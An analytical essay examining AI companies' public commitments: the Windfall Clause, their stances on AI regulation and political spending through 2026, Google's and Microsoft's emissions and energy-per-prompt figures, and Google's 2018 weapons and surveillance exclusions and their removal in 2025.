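When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm with profits large enough to owe anything. But Alphabet made about $120 billion before tax in 2024, in a world economy of about $111 trillion. Under the schedule, it would have owed 1% of the roughly $9 billion above the first threshold, or about $90 million.

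Payments under the clause depend on how concentrated AI profits are, not on how many jobs are lost. If AI profits come to 5% of gross world product and one signatory earns all of them, it owes about 0.81% of gross world product. If ten signatories earn 0.5% each, they owe 0.04% in total, about a twentieth as much, though just as many people may be out of work.

Signing early is supposed to make the promise affordable. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper with the same title, imagined a company with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit and then owing $488 billion a year forever. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million in today's terms, compared with the $414 million that the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash. (A discount rate of exactly 10% over the 41 years from 2019 to 2060 gives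 a figure closer to $980 million, which a large company could still afford.)

The legal case rests on the same calculation. Delaware law, which governs many large American corporations, allows directors to give company money to charity if the gift is reasonable and serves the company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge share options that later become worth billions. But if the chance of a windfall rises from 1% to 20%, the expected cost rises twentyfold, to at least $13 billion. The companies most likely to owe the money would therefore find the clause hardest to justify to their shareholders.

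O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall, but a clause needs only the consent of individual companies, and it could send money to countries that have no power to tax them. *Democratising AI* (2023) places the clause between philanthropy and taxation, because philanthropy is unreliable and taxes might not be enough if a few laboratories monopolised the profits. One of the benefits that O'Keefe and colleagues offer signatories is a lower risk of heavy taxes and hostile regulation, which is close to what critics mean by ethics washing, but a signatory would owe real money unless it used accounting tricks to hide the profit. Calculating the debt from the consolidated profits of the whole corporate group would prevent some of these tricks.

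Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled firms racing to build transformative AI and found that joining a windfall clause benefited them in a wide range of scenarios. Firms joined more often when the race was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to leave after learning how capable their rivals were. However, the model requires each firm to believe that the others will pay.

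No AI company appears to have adopted the clause. OpenAI had a related rule that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025, but the non-profit that controls it received a stake of about 26% and so still has a claim on future profits.

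## Regulation and environmental cost: the other two omissions

AI companies say very little about regulation in their principles, but elsewhere they have discussed it often and mostly supported it. In May 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. That month OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licences. Microsoft published a blueprint proposing licences for such models and for the data centres running them. In July Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Senate for a system of testing and auditing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was vaguer, telling senators in September that government was ultimately responsible for balancing innovation against safeguards.

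Congress was not close to voting on such a law, so agreeing with the idea had no practical consequences for the companies. Legislators have since drafted specific measures, including the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 1047 bill, and proposals in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI.

### What the companies did about actual laws

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets strict rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, and separate rules for the makers of general-purpose models. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep models such as GPT-3 out of the high-risk class. OpenAI had a reasonable case, because the danger of a general-purpose model depends a lot on what a customer does with it. But it made that case in a document it didn't publish, and the public learned of it only after Altman had spent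 weeks touring the world calling for regulation.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that model makers could sign to help show they complied with the Act. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing did not determine how the companies would behave. The Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The institute thinks this may be partly because it is unclear how far the duty extends.

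California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he vetoed it.

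OpenAI's opposition is the hardest to reconcile with its earlier statements. SB 1047 was milder than the system Altman had proposed to the Senate 15 months earlier, because it would not have required developers to get a licence before releasing anything. OpenAI replied that the federal government should set the rules for the most advanced AI. That view is reasonable, but no federal law was on offer, so in practice the alternative to SB 1047 was no law.

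The companies also disagreed about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to spare AI developers from differing state rules. In June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging senators to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that a ten-year ban was too blunt and proposed a national transparency standard. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

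In 2025 the United States had no national set of AI rules, so a ban on state rules would not have created a single standard. National rules would have advantages, because a model works the same way in Utah as in New York and a small firm would struggle to follow 50 sets of rules.

More recent drafts offer something in exchange for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would override state laws but also give AI firms a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. A company's position on the Senate draft is much more informative than its position on the 2025 ban, because it would have to accept federal power to block its own products in order to get rid of state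 rules.

The dispute over state AI laws continues. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, is still campaigning for one national rulebook. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that tech companies lost on pre-emption in the Senate and Connecticut.

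### Political spending in 2025 and 2026

Companies and their executives have also spent money to influence which legislators get elected. Most of it goes through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that its founders modelled it on a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped unseat a sceptical senator in 2024. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. The network supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Meta set up its own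 super PACs in 2025 to support state politicians who are friendly to AI.

Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money is spent on elections.

The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts the spending for him at $19 million, counting several pro-safety groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who promised on election night not to take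 cues from either company.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the cycle, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. The spending seems to have achieved little, but it is still evidence of what the donors wanted, perhaps better evidence than a policy paper because it cost them money.

But the donors are not always the companies. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that OpenAI has given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman's donations are personal, and that it supports "thoughtful regulation". This may all be accurate, but a voter in Manhattan still has to weigh OpenAI's stated support for regulation against an $8 million campaign, funded in part by its president, to defeat a man who wrote AI regulation.

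### The June 2026 executive order

A federal rule of a sort arrived in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their powerful models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST, the US standards agency, announced that the government's testing centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

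Trump postponed an order on early government access to AI models that he had planned to sign on 21 May. He reportedly did so after calls from tech industry leaders and David Sacks, his former AI czar, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a version allowing 30 days on 2 June.

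The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who may get it some time before the public does.

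The framework is voluntary for developers, and the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. Tech Policy Press points out that the May draft also ruled out licensing, even though some officials had talked about an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves American medicines. So the calls in May may have shortened the government's access, but the scheme wasn't compulsory before them.

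The White House then decided not to publish the framework. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported in August that officials had gone through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and that only a select group of companies would know the details. A company can therefore tell the public that it cooperates with government testing, while outsiders cannot find out what it agreed to or whether it complied.

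Amodei thought the order was too weak. In June he called for mandatory tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he also conceded that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported until then were "not enough", though they had seemed like all that was possible.

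### Amodei's November proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and set out five elements of a law for the companies building the most advanced AI:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would also have to test the models and submit to audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access close to an employee's.
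- Speed limits would prevent AI from taking over the whole job of improving AI.
- The government would be able to control the pace of the most advanced development.

One of the speed limits is a 60-to-90-day wait before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei would also let the government block training or releases. He opposes stopping altogether because he thinks it is infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

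*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes statements from other companies on the same day. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control and looked forward to helping governments "get this balance right". Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Only Amodei's statement had much detail that a legislator could put into a bill, and Suleyman's had none.

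Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. His argument is about fixed costs. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million. The large company might therefore welcome the law as a cheap way to get rid of competitors.

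Whether this would happen depends on which models the law covers. SB 1047 left out models that cost less than $100 million to train, and few start-ups spend that much. A high threshold would answer most of Sacks's objection, but it would also exempt smaller downloadable models, which worry safety advocates because anyone can strip out their safeguards. Amodei's outline can't fully satisfy both groups, whatever threshold is chosen.

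The capture theory also doesn't easily explain the power to block releases. A company trying to protect its lead would probably not ask for a regulator who could stop its best product, particularly under an administration that dislikes the company. But ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump had dismissed calls for limits on AI as a "conspiracy" in September, and a company risks little by asking for a law he won't sign.

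After Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know it was a bid for capture, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic has since brought in embedded evaluators, pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. These steps go some way towards meeting Sacks's challenge, but it is hard to tell how far, since only Anthropic knows how much the six-week delay set it back.

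In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticises Amodei from the other side. Amodei compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but Karpf objects that bank supervision works because the government can punish banks that ignore it. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Altman did postpone OpenAI's sale, citing safety work. Karpf seems right about supervision, and that is a reason to pass a law like Amodei's, not to reject it.

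### Promising to accept a law that nobody has written

A promise to support "thoughtful regulation" has the same weakness as a balancing test, because the company decides what counts as thoughtful. It can claim to support such regulation for years while opposing every bill on the grounds that none is thoughtful enough.

Naming a policy only partly clarifies what a company supports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework centred on mandatory testing before release, and finds that the evaluator can't block a release and that a developer may go ahead if the evaluator misses a deadline. Two companies could both endorse mandatory testing while one meant giving the evaluator a veto and the other meant only a paperwork requirement.

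OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an even weaker accord at the White House on 29 September. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", and Trump described it as "morally binding". It refers only vaguely to future laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks took it as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it "a start".

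A promise made before a law exists could still be meaningful if the company gave up a choice by making it. A company could publish the provisions it would accept, including the threshold and the penalty, and promise not to lobby or spend against any bill that contained them. It could also start following those provisions immediately. Anthropic (2026) has done part of this, with a framework that would require developers to test for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators, disclose the results and answer to the government. None of the five companies appears to have made the promise about lobbying, which would restrict them most.

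### Google's emissions and its 2030 goal

Google's AI principles contain no promise to limit emissions either, but the company has published environmental reports for 11 years, and these include numerical goals with target dates. Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* summarizes the latest report, published in June 2026. The figure for emissions since 2019 comes from ESG Dive.

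| | Change in 2025 | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | +18% | +81% |
| Electricity use | +37% | +250% |

Google's electricity use grew much faster than its emissions because it buys so much clean power. Under the usual accounting rules, a company can count the clean electricity it contracts for against the electricity it uses. Brandt (2026) could therefore report, in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, that Google's operational emissions fell by 2% in a year of record growth in electricity use. The increase in total emissions came from suppliers, who make the chips, steel and concrete for new data centres.

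Google's goal for 2030 is net zero, which it defines as halving its 2019 emissions and neutralising the remainder. To get from 81% above the 2019 level to 50% below it in five years, Google would have to cut emissions by about 23% every year, after a year in which they rose by 18%. It hasn't withdrawn the goal but now calls it "intentionally aspirational", and in the new report it admits that reaching its climate "moonshot" is "getting harder", as ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reports. Google had already stopped claiming to be carbon neutral, a status it had maintained partly by buying offsets, and Fortune (2024) described the 2030 goal as the replacement.

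Google's chosen highlights from its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) give a more favourable impression. They include 58 million tonnes of emissions that the company avoided and 41 million tonnes that its products, such as route suggestions in Google Maps, helped others avoid, but not the total that Google emitted. Trellis puts the 41 million tonnes at three times Google's footprint, which implies a footprint of about 14 million tonnes.

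Google's figure for its total emissions deserves more trust than its figure for avoided emissions. An auditor can check the total against electricity bills and suppliers' invoices, though the supply-chain part also involves a good deal of estimation. To calculate avoided emissions, Google compares what happened with what it thinks would have happened otherwise. A driver who took the efficient route, for example, might have taken it anyway.

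### Energy per prompt

In August 2025 Google published an estimate that the median text prompt to its Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, roughly what a television uses in nine seconds. It also reported that this figure had fallen 33-fold in a year. Both results are encouraging and consistent with the table above.

Suppose people send Gemini a billion such prompts a day. Google doesn't publish the real number.

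0.24 Wh × 1,000,000,000 = 240 megawatt-hours a day, or about 88 gigawatt-hours a year

That would supply around 8,000 American homes. If the energy per prompt then halves while the number of prompts grows tenfold, the total rises fivefold, to about 438 gigawatt-hours. The total falls only when efficiency improves faster than use grows.

By the same calculation, these prompts can explain little of the growth in Google's electricity use. Google used about 32 terawatt-hours in 2024, so an increase of 37% is about 12 terawatt-hours. Median text prompts alone would account for that only if people sent an extra 137 billion a day, or about 17 for every person on Earth. Most of the growth must come from uses that Google's estimate leaves out, such as training models, generating video, running agents, AI in Google's search results and renting computers to other companies.

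The median is also a poor guide to total energy use, which is the number of prompts multiplied by the mean. A few energy-intensive prompts can raise the mean without changing the median. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and the hundredth starts an agent that uses 100 watt-hours, the median is still 0.24 but the mean is about 1.24, five times as high. As more people use agents, the median will become a worse guide to the total.

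Google at least explained how it arrived at its number, whereas Altman gave no method when he wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours.

### Microsoft's emissions, and what nobody measures

Microsoft promised in 2020 to be carbon negative by 2030, removing more carbon than it emitted. In its 2025 sustainability report, it said its emissions for the year to June 2024 were 23.4% above their 2020 level. Google's were about 53% above their 2019 level by the end of 2024. Emissions therefore grew by about 5% a year at Microsoft and 9% at Google, so Microsoft was doing better, but it too was moving away from its goal. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baseline years and draw the boundaries of their supply chains differently.

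Such a comparison is possible only because both companies publish a quantity, a baseline and a deadline. Publishing these doesn't make a company keep its promise, and Google has fallen far behind the path to its 2030 target without any penalty. But anyone can see the shortfall, and each June Google has to publish the evidence or explain why it stopped.

There is no unit for measuring a company's support for regulation, and no baseline to compare it with. The nearest thing to an annual report is the lobbying disclosure that American law requires. A company must state which bills it lobbied on and how much it spent, but not whether it supported or opposed them.

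## Google's exclusion of weapons and surveillance, 2018 to 2025

Google's principles contained a firm promise about weapons for almost seven years, but never one about jobs, regulation or emissions. Google made the promise in June 2018, after thousands of employees objected to a contract it already had with the Pentagon.

### Project Maven and the staff protest

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out objects in the footage using computer vision, the branch of machine learning that deals with images. The immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, according to a Defense Department announcement quoted by DroneDJ, a drone news site.

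This kind of software learns from a large set of images in which people have marked objects such as trucks and buildings. In new footage, it draws a labelled box around anything that looks like one of those objects. An analyst then checks the boxes and can skip hours of footage showing only empty road.

Google's role in the project became public in March 2018. The company said it had supplied the military with tools from TensorFlow, its machine-learning software. It said the technology flagged images for a person to review and that the work involved only unclassified data and "non-offensive uses". TensorFlow is open source, so the Pentagon could have downloaded it without asking Google. But EFF, an American digital rights group, noted that a protest letter from Google's employees implied a larger role, in which the company also contributed its own engineers and expertise. EFF also expected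 that missiles would later hit some of the people and objects flagged.

Both descriptions of the work could be accurate. A program that labels a truck does not itself injure anyone, but an officer may order a strike on the truck because of the label.

In their letter, the employees told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* put the number of signatures at more than 4,000, and TechSpot has since put it at more than 4,600. TechSpot counted at least 13 employees who resigned, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that dozens did.

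On 1 June a Google executive reportedly told staff that the company would not seek to extend its work on Maven, according to the Arms Control Association. Google published its principles six days later, so it decided to leave Maven before it had any rule against such work. The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons* noted that the principles did not mention Maven directly. A Google representative told The Verge that the company would not have joined Maven if the principles had existed earlier.

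In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have. Because of the missing certifications, it might well have lost even without the principles. In December 2022, with the weapons clause still in place, Google won a share of the contract that replaced JEDI.

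### The list of June 2018

After its seven principles, Google set out four "AI applications we will not pursue":

- technologies likely to cause "overall harm", although Google would accept a material risk of harm if the benefits substantially outweighed it;
- weapons, along with "other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", meaning injury to people;
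- AI that collects or uses information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- any technology with a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The item on overall harm appears in a list of refusals, but it weighs a project's benefits against its harms. The other three items are categorical rules, with no exception for projects with large benefits.

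Google added that it would go on working with governments and the military "in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. This fell well short of the ban on all "warfare technology" that employees had asked for, which might have covered software for recruitment and training because armies recruit and train people to fight.

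On the same day, Google's cloud division told its customers that the company would "not support the use of AI for weaponized systems" and would give up some types of government contract. This wording is broader than the weapons clause. A program that predicts when a fighter jet's engine will fail is plainly AI for a weaponised system, but it doesn't injure anyone and its principal purpose is maintenance. A customer who read both posts couldn't have known which wording Google would apply.

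Under the last of the seven principles, which also bears on military work, Google would consider how closely a technology was "related to or adaptable to a harmful use", whether others already offered something similar, how large its effects would be, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or building something to order. The disagreement over Maven was partly about this last factor, because providing TensorFlow is very different from sending engineers.

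Google called the principles "concrete standards", but it also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". A later copy on Google's website adds a sentence under the four exclusions that is not in the June 2018 post: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." Readers of the later copy had fair warning that the list could change, though "evolve" hardly suggests that Google might remove the list.

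### How far the key phrases reached

The weapons clause does not make clear whether it covers all weapons. In "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose…", the condition about purpose may apply only to the other technologies, in which case the clause excludes every weapon. If the condition applies to weapons too, the clause excludes only those weapons meant mainly to injure people. The word "other" slightly favours the narrower reading, because it implies that weapons are one example of technologies with that purpose. Google's explanation further down that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons" favours the wider one.

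The phrase "principal purpose" permits technology for which injuring people is only a secondary purpose. Adding "or implementation" extends the clause to at least some products that a customer has put to a new use. Whether it covers a product can depend on whether use is measured across the whole model or for a single copy. Suppose a language model answers a billion prompts a day, and 10,000 of them help officers choose targets. That is 0.001% of the model's use, which nobody would call its principal implementation, but choosing targets might be the only use of a copy installed in a targeting office.

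Whether software would "directly facilitate" injury is better judged by how much it helps to single out particular people for attack than by how many human decisions come in between. Tracking a convoy for a strike the same evening would meet that test, unlike working out which roads a flood has closed. With drone video, an analyst confirms the label, a commander approves the strike and a crew fires, and Google could argue that each of these decisions makes its own contribution less direct. But if one human decision were enough to break the link, a telescopic sight wouldn't directly facilitate injury either, since the soldier still chooses whether to shoot, and the phrase would cover very little.

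The surveillance exclusion had a much larger gap, because it applied only to surveillance that broke "internationally accepted norms", and states disagree about what those are. In Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*, Peter Asaro, who had organised a letter from academics against Maven, described the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance as "all contested and debated".

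One possible source of these accepted norms is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have ratified and which forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. Yet several of those countries intercept foreigners' communications in bulk. Google didn't explain whether it meant the norms that governments sign, which would have excluded a good deal of surveillance, or the norms they observe, which would have excluded little.

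### Four cases under the 2018 text

The table applies the 2018 exclusions to four kinds of military work.

| Case | Did the 2018 text forbid it? | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling drone video | Unclear. Yes, if analysts mainly use the labels to find people to attack | "directly facilitate"; for the surveillance exclusion, "internationally accepted norms" |
| Cloud storage for logistics | No | "AI"; "principal purpose" |
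| Missile defence | Yes, if the clause covers all weapons. Probably not, if it covers only those meant to injure | "injury to people" |
| A general-purpose language model used in choosing targets | No, if the whole model counts. Probably yes, if the targeting system counts | "principal purpose or implementation" |

Cloud storage is the only easy case. The list began with a promise not to "design or deploy AI" in the excluded areas, and a database of spare parts isn't AI. Even if Google added a model to forecast demand for the parts, its principal purpose would be to keep shelves stocked. The answer might change if the stock were ammunition and the model decided which gun battery to resupply first. (Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, led to a much larger dispute about ordinary computing services.)

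Missile defence is a hard case because an interceptor is a weapon, but it destroys a missile with nobody on board. People who object to weapons because of what they do to people have little reason to oppose it, though anyone who doesn't want to work for arms manufacturers would still have good reason to. The employees who signed the letter probably included both groups.

In 2018, Google took a stricter view of drone video analysis than its principles required. It could have defended Maven as permissible because a person reviewed every flagged image, but its representative told The Verge that it would have stayed out. Google evidently meant to avoid work close to what the principles prohibited. But it didn't put this in writing, so later management could take on such work without changing the principles.

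The clause was useful even though it gave a clear answer in only one of these four cases. The cases were chosen to be hard, and it gave clear answers in many others. It forbade drones that find and shoot people and guidance software for anti-tank missiles, whatever the benefits. It also helped in the unclear cases, because Google would have had to explain why labelling drone video did not "directly facilitate" injury, and anyone could have judged the explanation.

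### What Google removed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its seven principles and four exclusions with three principles and no exclusions. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found from a copy in the Internet Archive that the earlier list was still online on 30 January.

Google announced the new principles in a post by James Manyika and Demis Hassabis (2025), *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*. Manyika was a senior vice-president at Google, and Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind. They discussed Google's annual report on responsible AI and a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework before the principles, and didn't mention that Google had removed the exclusions. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred it to a blog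 post that didn't mention the old promises.

The old exclusions correspond to the new text as follows.

| Excluded in 2018 | Nearest wording in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Benefits must "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons, and technology that directly facilitates injury | None |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | "Promoting privacy and security" |
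| Technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Human oversight and due diligence "to align with" international law and human rights |

Google kept the balancing test almost unchanged and now applies it to everything. It also kept its commitment to international law, but weakened it. The 2018 principles excluded any project with an unlawful purpose. In the 2025 text, Google promises "appropriate" oversight, due diligence and feedback, aimed at user goals and social responsibility as well as at the law. A manager could cite a completed review as evidence of keeping that promise, even if the reviewers had approved something doubtful. In the post, Manyika and Hassabis made a slightly firmer promise that Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights.

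Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai on 19 February. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), they called the new language vague and complained that it gave no guidelines on which technologies Google would or wouldn't develop. They asked whether Google was already working on anything that could count as a weapon, and whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before any project that conflicted with the 2018 principles. To commit to that, Google would have had to keep checking its projects against the list it had just deleted.

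The principles still contained the new benefit-and-risk sentence on 24 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks* (2026), an entry in a service that tracks companies' terms.

### The reasons for the revision

One of several reasons Manyika and Hassabis gave was that AI had changed since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, almost as pervasive as mobile phones. This is true, and it was a good reason to revise the phrase "principal purpose", which is hard to apply to a model with many uses. But the argument doesn't apply to missile guidance software, which is as specialised as it was in 2018.

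Another reason Google gave was that common standards now existed. It cited frameworks from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies, and noted that it based its own annual report on one from NIST, the US standards agency. Such frameworks mostly help a company identify and manage risks. They don't cover whether it should make weapons, and the European Union's AI Act explicitly excludes systems used only for military purposes. A company that relied on these standards instead of the weapons clause would therefore have no rule on weapons.

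Their best argument was geopolitical. They saw a global competition for AI leadership, thought democracies should win it, and wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Hassabis went further in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google had a duty to help where it was uniquely able to. Someone who believes Ukraine should be able to shoot down the missiles fired at its cities will find it hard to defend a rule that bars Google from helping.

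This argument supports removing or narrowing the weapons clause, but not removing the surveillance exclusion. Manyika and Hassabis wanted AI development to follow "core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". A democracy with those values shouldn't need surveillance that violates accepted norms. If the norms were too vague, Google could have named the ones it meant.

The argument doesn't require removing the whole weapons clause either. Google could have made an exception for defence against missiles and drones, or replaced the clause with a narrower one against lethal autonomous weapons, which Hassabis told Axios he still opposed. Either change would have let Google help democracies defend themselves while leaving outsiders a rule they could check.

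Hassabis told Axios that another reason was the wide availability of capable models. He considered much of the technology "commoditized" because there were so many Chinese, Western and open-source models to choose from. Google's refusal would not protect anyone if an army could get an equally good model elsewhere.

But the same fact weakens the case for helping. If the Pentagon can buy an equally good model from someone else, it doesn't need Google's, and a refusal does democracy little harm. Every supplier can also argue that the customer could go elsewhere. If five companies each reason this way, all five will sell, and none will feel responsible for the result. Human Rights Watch (2025) warned that Google's change appeared likely to end in "a race to the bottom", and this is one way it could happen.

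Hassabis partly avoids the problem by treating custom work separately. In the February post, he and Manyika promised to consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on technology that was already widely available. He later named cyber defence and biosecurity as the custom work Google planned to do. These priorities are sensible, but the principles don't limit Google to them.

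### The same cases under a balancing test

The change can be stated exactly. Write b for a project's likely benefits, r for its foreseeable risks and k for whatever multiple counts as "substantially". Ignoring the other exclusions, the two versions permit the following:

- 2018: a project goes ahead only if b > k × r and the weapons clause doesn't cover it.
- 2025: a project goes ahead only if b > k × r.

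The new rule permits everything the old one did, and also any weapon whose benefits Google judges to be large enough. Google has never put a number on how large the benefits must be, so it can apply a stricter or looser standard from one project to the next.

It is also hard to assign a value to r for weapons. Injuries from most products are accidents and obviously count as risks, but a weapon is supposed to injure people. Suppose a system that helps an invaded country aim its artillery would save 100 civilians, kill 40 of the invading soldiers and kill 5 civilians by mistake. If only the mistakes count as risks, the benefits outweigh them by 20 to 1. If the soldiers' deaths count too, the ratio is about 2.2 to 1. The 2025 text doesn't specify which deaths to count, so a reviewer could reject the project on one reading and easily approve it on the other.

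None of the four cases is now forbidden outright.

Whether labelling drone video is acceptable depends on its consequences. Better labels might prevent strikes on the wrong truck, or they might make strikes so much easier that more civilians die in total. To find out, Google would need figures on who was hit and why, and most of those would be secret.

Google's principles allowed cloud storage for logistics before the revision and still do. The revision does the most good in missile defence, because the benefits are obvious, few people get hurt, and Google no longer has to worry about whether an interceptor counts as a weapon under the old weapons clause.

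The language model used in choosing targets is the hardest case to assess under the new test. Google has to estimate the benefits and risks before it signs a contract, when it doesn't know what officers will ask the model. If the model runs on a classified network, Google may never find out. The contract reported in April 2026 makes this harder because it allows any lawful government purpose, so Google has to make one estimate for all uses together, from spell-checking to air strikes. Frequent, harmless uses such as spell-checking could easily outweigh the rest in that estimate.

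### Whether the principles changed

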